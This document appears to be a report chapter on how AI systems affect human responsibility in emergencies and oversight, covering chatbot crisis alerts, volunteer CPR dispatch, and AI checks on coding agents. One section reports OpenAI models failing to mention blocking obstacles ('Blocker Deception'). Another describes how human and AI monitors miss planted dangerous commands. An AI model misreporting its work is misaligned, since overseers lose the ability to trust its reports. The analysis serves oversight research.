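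Researchers could test whether passers-by leave an emergency in a driverless taxi to the company that runs it. They could park a taxi with an actor slumped in the back seat, using a driverless taxi in some trials and an ordinary taxi whose driver had stepped away in others, and count how many people knocked on the window or phoned for help. If fewer did so for the driverless taxi, the researchers could repeat the trials with a sign on its door saying that nobody was monitoring the car, to see whether passers-by had been relying on the remote staff.

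## AI agents as first responders

A passer-by who reads that nobody is monitoring a driverless taxi knows that she has to call for help herself. In 2019, a patrol robot in Huntington Park, California, gave people the impression that someone was monitoring it. It was marked "POLICE" in large letters and had an emergency alert button. When a fight broke out in the car park of Salt Lake Park, a witness named Cogo Guebara pressed the button, expecting it to call the police.

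According to IFLScience's *Californian RoboCop had to deal with its first crime*, the robot's button was connected to its manufacturer, not the police. Guebara, a witness, kept pressing it, and the robot told her to step out of the way. It then continued along its programmed route, stopping now and then to tell people to keep the park clean. IFLScience says another witness, Rudy Espericuta, phoned the police. Gizmodo's *Useless police robot fails to call for help when needed* reports only that someone had to call 911, and that fifteen minutes later a woman left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head.

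Guebara tried to get help immediately, but she used a device that could not summon it. Nobody recorded how long this delayed the 911 call, and the other witness might have phoned no sooner without the robot, so the incident doesn't prove that the robot did any harm. It does show that harm is most likely when a machine cannot summon anyone. In that case, q is zero and the total response is h, so if even a few people leave the call to the machine, victims are worse off than with no machine.

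### What the machine can do and what it leaves to people

An AI agent can respond to an emergency in four ways, and each leaves different work for the people nearby.

| What the system can do | Example | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software that recognises a cardiac arrest from an emergency call | Believe the alert and send help |
| Advise | A chatbot that displays a helpline number | Make the call |
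| Summon | An app that alerts trained volunteers nearby | Answer the alert, get there and treat the patient |
| Act on the scene | A car that brakes before it hits someone | Nothing, if the brakes work in time |

A system can also do part of the work on the scene. Drones in Sweden have delivered defibrillators, which give an electric shock that can restore a normal heartbeat. But *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often don't attach the device even when it arrives before the ambulance.

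It is hard to tell from the outside which of these things a system can do. The same AI model may be able to place phone calls in one product and only write text in another, so people can't rely on their experience with the first to judge the second. Wrongly assuming that the system has called for help is the more serious mistake, because it may leave a victim with no help at all, while wrongly assuming that it hasn't leads to a duplicate call that takes up a little of a dispatcher's time.

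### When somebody in crisis talks to a chatbot

A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts late at night may have told nobody else. No bystander is present for the chatbot to displace, but the conversation could replace a call to a friend or a helpline, or lead to one.

OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage users in distress to contact helplines, emergency services or people they trust. Adults can now also nominate one other adult for the company to alert (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The nominee has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them first. A small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the alert, and aims to do so in under an hour. Parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's can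 receive similar alerts.

The alert contains no transcript. It says that the user may be having a difficult time and, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, "we encourage you to check in with them". This is a sensible way to avoid diffusion of responsibility, because it gives one simple task to one person who has already agreed to the role.

OpenAI tells the user that it may notify the contact, but the published steps include no later message confirming whether it did. The user could therefore wait for a friend to call after reviewers have decided against an alert. An hour is also too long for a person in immediate danger, who still needs the helpline or an ambulance.

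Like the green "OK" light in the flight experiments, the absence of an alert could also mislead the friend into thinking that all is well. The user may have confided in a different chatbot, or the reviewers may be behind. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review.

### Does the chatbot replace a friend or prompt a call?

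OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how often an alert leads to a conversation, and whether chatbots reduce or increase contact with other people in a crisis is an open question. The total-response formula gives the share of users a chatbot must connect with another person to avoid lowering the total. Suppose 40% of people in crisis would contact somebody if they had no chatbot, and 25% of those the chatbot fails to connect still contact somebody on their own. The chatbot must then connect at least 20% of its users. If only 10% would still reach out on their own, it must connect at least a third.

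Surveys of chatbot use can't supply these numbers. If a survey found that heavy users were lonelier, it wouldn't show whether the chatbot had replaced their friends or whether people without friends had turned to the chatbot. Asking users whether the chatbot made them more likely to phone somebody is not much more reliable, since the students in the seizure experiment were wrong about what had influenced them. The number of times a company displayed a helpline also doesn't measure how many people called.

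To test whether the trusted contact feature prompts users to talk to other people, OpenAI could invite a random selection of users to set up a trusted contact. It could leave the feature available to everyone else, so that no one is denied help, and later ask both groups how often they had talked to friends, relatives or a helpline when they were struggling. If the invited group reported more of these conversations, the feature would probably be prompting them. The experiment would not show whether ChatGPT as a whole prompts such conversations, because both groups would be using it.

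### The Tumbler Ridge account

When a user seems to threaten other people, the provider has to decide whether to tell the police without the user's consent. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had closed a ChatGPT account belonging to the shooter about eight months earlier and had not told the police.

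O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the shooter's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the shooter's name became public, the company found a second account that its system for detecting banned users had missed, and gave it to the police.

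*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Staff may have disagreed about whether the account met it. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites reports that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact Canadian police. Edelson is a law firm campaigning against OpenAI over the case, so its framing needs some caution.

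The public record is still incomplete. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), a magazine article about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT shocked British Columbia's attorney general in September, but the article did not describe its sources. A month later, OpenAI was contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

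According to OpenAI, its software detected the user. The process broke down at escalation, as it often does on hospital wards, and the people who decided were duty-holders. There is no sign that a friend, teacher or relative held back because they expected OpenAI to act, so this is not a case of displacement. The provider may be the only party that sees a warning in a private chat. If so, there is little human action to displace, and almost any successful referral raises the total response. Nobody can say whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, because that would have depended on what the police found and could lawfully do.

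Banning the account enforced the company's rules but did nothing to protect the people at risk. OpenAI could also no longer observe the user through that account, and the second account went undetected.

### What OpenAI changed, and what 200 referrals mean

O'Leary writes that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and that a referral no longer depends on the user having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

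According to her letter, the work with experts dates to "several months" earlier, so it may have begun before the shooting. In that case, the improved criteria could have changed the outcome only if someone had gone back to accounts that reviewers had already closed. A provider that lowers its threshold should probably re-examine the cases that fell just short of the old one.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure for comparison. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in 2027 and describes new limits on practical information about weapons for users under 18.

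Without more figures, we can't tell whether 200 is far too many or far too few. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that violence is a common topic in fiction, history and news. Planned attacks, however, are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100 million users are planning one. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a company would want people to review the flags before calling the police, and why reviewers who see mostly harmless cases might come to expect them.

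*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a law that would require providers to report serious threats after experts screen the cases. It concedes that an unexpected police visit can startle people and lead to serious harm, and that such a law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it was not necessarily clear that there was a credible threat of imminent harm. Geist favours requiring more transparency over more police reports. Transparency would be useful under either approach. If OpenAI published how many accounts it flagged, reviewed and referred, and how many referrals the police considered credible, outsiders could at least estimate the downsides of a lower threshold. It would be harder to find the threats OpenAI missed, just as it is harder to find the gunshots that sensors miss.

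### Alerts that bring trained people to the scene

A machine can find more bystanders to help instead of taking over their job. The best tests of this approach concern cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) uses repeated chest compressions to keep some blood moving until a defibrillator or an ambulance arrives.

In Stockholm, Mattias Ringh and colleagues recruited 9,828 volunteers trained in CPR. When dispatchers sent an ambulance to a suspected cardiac arrest, a computer located volunteers within 500 metres by their mobile phones and alerted them, except in a randomly chosen control group. Healio's *CPR before EMS arrival beneficial; cellphone dispatch of laypersons effective* (2015) reports that the trial covered 667 cardiac arrests and that the alerts raised the share of patients given bystander CPR from 48% to 62%.

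Pagnoni and colleagues add that survival after one month did not differ significantly. This is easy to miss because Karolinska Institutet's *Swift intervention doubles survival rate from cardiac arrest* (2015) announced the trial together with a different study of more than 30,000 Swedish patients, which found that 10.5% of those who received early CPR survived for 30 days, compared with 4% of the others. The doubling in the headline therefore refers to early CPR, not the phone alerts.

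A larger Danish trial, HeartRunner, examined survival directly. Researchers randomised 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests in and around Copenhagen to the standard response with or without alerts to volunteers. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported the results in August.

| Outcome | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm: CPR from a bystander | 48% | 62% |
| Denmark, volunteers 3 to 9 minutes away: CPR from a bystander | 75% | 86% |
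| Denmark, volunteers 3 to 9 minutes away: shock from a bystander | 6% | 14% |
| Denmark, volunteers 3 to 9 minutes away: alive after 30 days | 14% | 13% |
| Denmark, volunteers under 3 minutes away: alive after 30 days | 17% | 15% |

The alerts clearly raised the total response, but neither difference in survival was statistically significant. Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, attributes the lack of a detectable survival benefit to ambulances arriving in about seven minutes, which left volunteers little time to make a difference. Alerts may do more where ambulances are slower, but that remains to be tested. The American College of Cardiology's *Activating Volunteer System Increases Bystander CPR, AED Use and Improves Survival* (2023) reports better survival in an earlier multi-site study. However, Folke describes the evidence available before his trial as observational, and volunteers who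 arrive early may be reaching patients who already have better chances. In a Swiss observational study, *What is the effect of volunteer community responders network* (2025), Pugnale, Galofaro and colleagues found more CPR and defibrillator use when volunteers intervened, but no independent link with survival.

People already at the scene might have done less because they expected a volunteer. If so, the volunteers more than made up for it, because the trials counted CPR from anyone who was there before the ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned whether the system was used and measured the combined human response in both cases, a comparison that studies of gunshot sensors lack.

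### How many alerts turn into help

An alert helps only if someone reaches the patient. Pagnoni and colleagues cite a survey of people who use PulsePoint, an American alert app. Only 23% of those notified responded, and 28% of the responders did not reach the scene. Of those who arrived, 32% found somebody who appeared to be in cardiac arrest. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 17 of every 100 notified users reach the scene and about five find a patient. Of the responders who arrived before the ambulance and found a true arrest, 79% started CPR, so reluctance at the patient's side was not the main problem.

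Alerting more people could compensate for each volunteer's low chance of arriving. If each of ten volunteers independently has a 17% chance of arriving, the chance that at least one does is 84%. But a locked front door would stop all ten, and volunteers who know that nine others got the same message may be less inclined to go. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial* (Brooks, Tallon and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial of PulsePoint. A trial could also vary how many other volunteers each person is told about, which would measure diffusion of responsibility directly.

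Dispatchers can also keep an alert from going out. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that dispatchers in the Danish capital region activated the volunteer system in only 57% of 4,320 eligible cardiac arrests. Some decisions not to alert volunteers were probably sensible, for example when an ambulance was already close. But dispatchers alerted volunteers for 59.3% of men over 80 and only 45.5% of women of that age, a gap that surprised the dispatchers. One possible reason is that cardiac arrest takes longer to recognise in women, and the ambulance is nearly there by then.

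### Correct alerts that dispatchers did not act on

Software might help dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest sooner. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert.

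The analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the model had detected. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1% of them, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, although the model's alerts came roughly 20 seconds earlier. In 22 cases, the dispatcher failed to recognise an arrest that the software had correctly flagged on the main screen.

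The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the model, since about 82% of its alerts were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the model did not explain its alerts, so a dispatcher who had heard nothing alarming could not check them. Obeying every alert would have increased urgent ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%, which seems a fairly small increase for 54 more recognised arrests across the two groups. But dispatchers handle one call at a time, and any single alert was probably false.

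The result does not quite show that the alerts were useless, because the trial could easily have missed a real improvement of two or three percentage points. Blomberg's team had planned for a difference of ten points, but dispatchers without alerts did so well that even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5. The trial also included slightly fewer calls than planned.

The trial has a more basic limit as a test of displacement, because it included only calls that the model had flagged, and complacency would show up in calls that the model missed. The model missed about 167 (15%) of the 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed. If dispatchers had come to rely on the alerts, they might have recognised fewer of these than before the software arrived. Testing this would require a comparison with a period, or a group of dispatchers, without the software.

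### Design rules and how well tested they are

A machine should state plainly whether it has called for help. "I have called an ambulance" and "I cannot call anyone, phone 911 now" make clear to a witness who has to make the call, while "help is available" could mean either. If a call fails, the machine should correct its message immediately. This rule follows from the volunteer's dilemma and fits what happened in Huntington Park, but it appears to be untested. It could also backfire, because a person who hears that an ambulance is coming might stop looking for ways to help in the meantime. To test this, researchers could stage the same emergency with each message and count first aid as well as phone calls.

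The announcement should therefore include a task, such as starting CPR or meeting the ambulance at the gate, and the machine should assign each task to one identifiable person. The experiment with internet chat groups partly tested this rule. People answered faster when a question named one of them, though answering a question is much easier than giving first aid. Some volunteer systems already tell each person whether to fetch a defibrillator or go straight to the patient.

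However, people don't always do the task they are given. *Effect of Smartphone Dispatch of Volunteer Responders on Automated External Defibrillators* (2023) reports a randomised trial with 947 Swedish patients, in which researchers instructed some volunteers to collect a defibrillator on the way and others to go directly to the patient. Bystanders attached a defibrillator to 13.2% of patients in the first group and 9.5% in the second, a difference that may be due to chance. Only 31% of the volunteers using the app followed their instructions. According to Karolinska Institutet (2022), the researchers think that many volunteers had a defibrillator close at hand and decided for themselves what the situation required. Since both groups received a task, the trial doesn't show whether assigning tasks is better than a general appeal, but it does suggest that trained people need some freedom to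 depart from their instructions.

Designers should also keep the ordinary human route to emergency services open. A help button should connect to an emergency dispatcher or say clearly that it doesn't, and nobody should have to get past a chatbot to reach a person. Dispatchers should never doubt a caller because a nearby sensor hasn't raised an alarm. The Danish trial supports keeping the human route only indirectly, because it added volunteers to the standard response. It shows that an alert system can work alongside emergency services, but it didn't test replacing any part of them.

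Finally, whoever installs such a system should measure what people do before and after. As with gunshot sensors and hospital alerts, they should count human calls separately from automatic ones and look for emergencies that the machine missed. These measurements can lead to changes that might help victims. After the Danish researchers found how often dispatchers left the volunteer system unused, they discussed the results with the staff, and the emergency service made the activation button easier to reach during a call. Hildebrandt reports that dispatchers have used the system more often since. In Huntington Park, the times of Guebara's button presses and of the first 911 call would have shown how much time, if any, the injured woman lost because of the robot.

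## AI agents as overseers

Most AI agents do routine work rather than respond to emergencies. The person best placed to catch an agent's mistakes is usually the one who gave it the task, and she is a duty-holder because checking the agent is part of her job. Increasingly, a second AI system also checks the agent, and may review code before a colleague reads it, sort security alerts before an analyst opens them, or decide whether an agent can run a command. The safety this adds depends on how carefully people still check for themselves.

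### Why two checkers are not twice as safe

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of serious errors and a human reviewer working alone catches 80%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of errors, so together they catch 98%. Now suppose the human relaxes because the AI has already looked, and catches only 30% of the errors the AI missed. Both then miss 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%, so together they catch 93%. They still catch more than the human would alone, but three and a half times as many errors get through as when their misses were independent.

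The human's detection rate can also be low when neither checker has become less careful. Some errors are hard for everyone to see, so both checkers tend to miss the same ones.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article by the political scientist Scott Sagan, warns that more guards could make a site less secure, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every component at once. A spare engine keeps an aircraft flying if another engine fails, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Likewise, an added guard could secretly work for the attackers. The second reason is social shirking, or diffusion of responsibility among guards. The third is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected.

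*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's argument on a computer. In the simulation, common-mode errors made the site less secure as it hired more guards, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did no damage by itself but left the site more exposed to a common-mode error. Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they are coherent, not that real guards behave this way.

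The size of the effect matters a great deal, as Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out in reply. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with versions in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they are otherwise independent, works out as follows:

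| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 each time | Times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |

In Sagan's version, two guards are the best number, while in the last column extra guards keep helping. Bunn thought the multiplying versions more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their operators evidently don't believe that effectiveness falls to zero at six. He also argued that greater numbers might make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. But there was no public data on which curve was right, so Bunn proposed testing this with mock attacks.

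All three of Sagan's problems can arise with AI overseers. Common-mode error is the most obvious, because an agent and its reviewer may be built on the same model. Even different models can make the same mistakes. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

### A test with planted dangerous commands

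The closest thing to Bunn's mock attacks comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code used to ask for permission before most actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic also reports that people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, which is ample time for the habit to form.

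According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, called auto mode, in which an AI classifier blocks actions that seem destructive or reach outside the user's own environment. Its published figures give this breakdown:

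| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| AI check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| AI check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the AI check caught 89%. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI check's rate stayed flat.

The table also shows how little a second checker can add. Adding a tester to the AI check would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses were independent of the AI's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the AI allowed. They caught six, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.005). The testers weren't relying on the AI check, so complacency about it can't explain the shortfall. The commands that the AI missed were probably harder for people to recognize as dangerous too.

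In the total-response formula, p was only 13.6% here, so the AI check would help even if people stopped looking altogether. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Careful reviewers might do much better, and the threshold would be higher for them.

A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in a mode that skips all permission requests, so the alternative to an AI check in those sessions was often no check. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

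Overcompensation could still offset some of the gain. People leave agents to work for longer when an AI check is running, and at businesses that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes for merging. But the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and the AI check missed 11%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the AI check to miss as many as the testers did. This comparison leaves out severity, and one missed command can do more damage if people start trusting agents with more valuable systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

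Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in users and tasks could explain some of the gap.

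### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

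A supervisor who stops approving each command may still be doing her job. Approving every command requires hundreds of small decisions, nearly all about harmless steps, and she sees each step before its result. If she lets the agent work and watches the whole task, she can judge whether it is heading in the right direction, and she may have more attention left for the decisions that matter. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people judge better when requests are rare and cover something substantial. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

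Interruptions may rise with experience simply because experienced users more often let the agent work without approvals. A person who approves each step has little need to interrupt, because the agent already stops for her. In the extreme case where all interruptions happened in sessions without approvals, new users would have interrupted about 25% of turns in those sessions (5% divided by 20%) and experienced users about 22% (9% divided by 40%). Experienced users would then be no more watchful than new users. The Decoder, a technology news site, also treated the difference as small, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

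The experienced users are also unusual. The comparison covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. Some people who trusted the agent less may have stopped using it before reaching that number.

An interruption usually doesn't mean that somebody has caught a dangerous mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. To find out whether experienced users are better overseers, researchers would have to plant faults in long runs and count how many faults those users stop.

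Interrupting also comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking people to approve only those actions would mean about one request per 125 actions. People might read such rare requests carefully, although approving them can still become routine if they almost always turn out to be harmless.

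The shift may also be less safe outside programming. Anthropic points out that people can test software before releasing it, whereas checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it. People already seem less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic detected human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and it treats both figures as upper bounds because its method sometimes counted involvement that hadn't occurred.

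### When an agent leaves out the obstacle

An overseer who steps in only when something looks wrong depends on the agent to show what went wrong, which agents do to some extent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

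In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced them.

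The earlier formula for a silent machine shows how much an agent's reporting rate matters. Suppose that an obstacle blocks 10% of tasks. If the agent reports 90% of obstacles, there is a 1.1% chance that a task was blocked when the report mentions no obstacle. If the agent reports only half, the chance is 5.3%. The overseer can't tell from such a report which kind of agent she has.

A person who gets a clean report also has less reason to look further, so a less candid agent could lower both q and h. She can protect herself by asking which files the agent opened and which tests it ran, then checking a few of the answers. This takes time, and it works only if she does it even when nothing seems wrong.

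### Human reviewers after an AI reviewer

Programmers usually ask a colleague to review new code before it goes into use, and AI reviewers now often comment first. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues tested how this affects the human review in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025). They asked 29 experts to review programs with or without an automatically generated review to start from.

The expert reviewers considered most of the AI's comments valid. When they had an AI review, they concentrated on the places it had marked instead of searching the rest of the code. They reported more minor problems than they did without it, but not a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time. Unlike the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot, these reviewers visibly changed where they looked.

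Here the AI displaced some human searching, but this didn't clearly lower the total number of problems found, because the AI's findings made up for some of what people no longer looked for. Current models would probably find more of the serious problems, which would raise q, but they would also give reviewers more reason to look no further than the lines the AI marked.

An AI that sorts alerts changes the human's job differently. Suppose ten of 10,000 alerts are real, and the software passes on nine of those ten along with 1% of the false ones. The analyst now sees about 109 alerts, and one in 12 is real, compared with one in 1,000 before. If she acts on 80% of the real alerts she sees, she handles about seven of the ten. Someone facing all 10,000 might easily do worse, given how people respond to alarms in hospitals and control centres.

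However, nobody looks at the alerts the software discards, so h is zero for them by design, no matter how diligent the analyst is. An organisation could send her a small random sample of discarded alerts, which would take some of her time but show what the software was missing.

### Who gets the blame afterwards

Fear of blame helps keep duty-holders checking, however good the machine is. If using a machine also reduces the blame, they have less reason to check.

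In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) ran an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. The agent was another person for 76 participants and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had set the algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room. They then drew one of the answers that counted at random, and another participant got a bonus only if it was correct. That participant could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (four euros).

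| Average adjustment after a wrong answer | Used own work | Delegated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was a person | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.559 |
| Agent was an algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 | 0.041 |

Even after a failure, people gave a small reward on average, so "less punishment" here means a bigger reward. Workers who had delegated to the algorithm and failed got about 44 cents more than those who had failed by themselves. Delegating to a person made no detectable difference. After a correct answer, rewards did not differ significantly by who had done the work.

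The evidence for a difference between algorithm and person is weaker than it appears from the two p-values. Feier and colleagues tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference.

The participants didn't exploit the leniency, either. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance, and people delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly themselves. But they had no experience of how others would judge them. A manager who sees colleagues escape criticism by saying "the system approved it" could quickly learn that delegating to a system reduces blame.

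Handing over a decision is also different from supervising one. Feier and colleagues cite research in which people who monitored an AI got less blame for its wrongdoing than people who worked alone. They also cite the opposite worry that an overseer can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures she had no real power to prevent. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. Overseers may stop checking if they expect too little blame, or reject good work to protect themselves if they expect to be blamed for everything.

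### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example from a face on a camera, the article normally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this requirement. Separate checks matter because a second person who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it.

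Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it six days before it was due to start. Under the European Union's *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment. It will apply to high-risk AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Most ordinary coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so the article will not determine how people supervise them.

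Making people aware of automation bias is a modest demand, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning increased checking, and participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. But a warning did not help Skitka's students notice what their aid had missed. Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to prescribe particular forms of supervision, and that a duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Article 14 doesn't contain such a duty. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion, but its 13.6% figure supports it.

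### Remedies and what they cost

Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study in which participants showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In Kupfer's own experiment, only reading about their responsibility had no such effect on participants. The difference is probably whether anyone will check the result. Accountability therefore takes a lot of work, because someone has to establish afterwards which decisions were right. It can also fail if managers reward speed more visibly than accuracy.

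Letting people experience the machine's failures during training also helps. Kupfer and colleagues describe studies of process control in which people who had seen the system fail in training relied on it less later. But this training may also lead people to reject good advice. A reviewer who checks everything twice after one memorable failure loses much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

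Another option is to give the job back to people from time to time. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had volunteers fly a simulator while a computer monitored the engines. All the groups were poor at noticing the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some volunteers then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. After the computer took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures than volunteers who had never taken the task back.

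During those ten minutes, though, the system loses whatever the machine does better than people. If programmers reviewed a tenth of Claude Code's commands without the AI check, and both performed as they did in Anthropic's test, overall detection would fall from 89% to about 81%. The check could keep running unseen during the manual periods and block what people missed, but people would still have to believe that their own judgement counted.

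Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and the screener finds out straight away whether she caught them. Airports do this because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

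An effective AI reviewer creates this problem for the person who reviews after it. If 1% of changes contain a serious error and the AI removes 90% of those, only about one in 1,000 of the changes that reach the person still has one. Planted errors would make the search worthwhile again. Anthropic's swapped commands could serve as a model, since the danger existed only in the text on the screen. But Anthropic used the swaps to measure people and did not test whether regular use makes people more vigilant.

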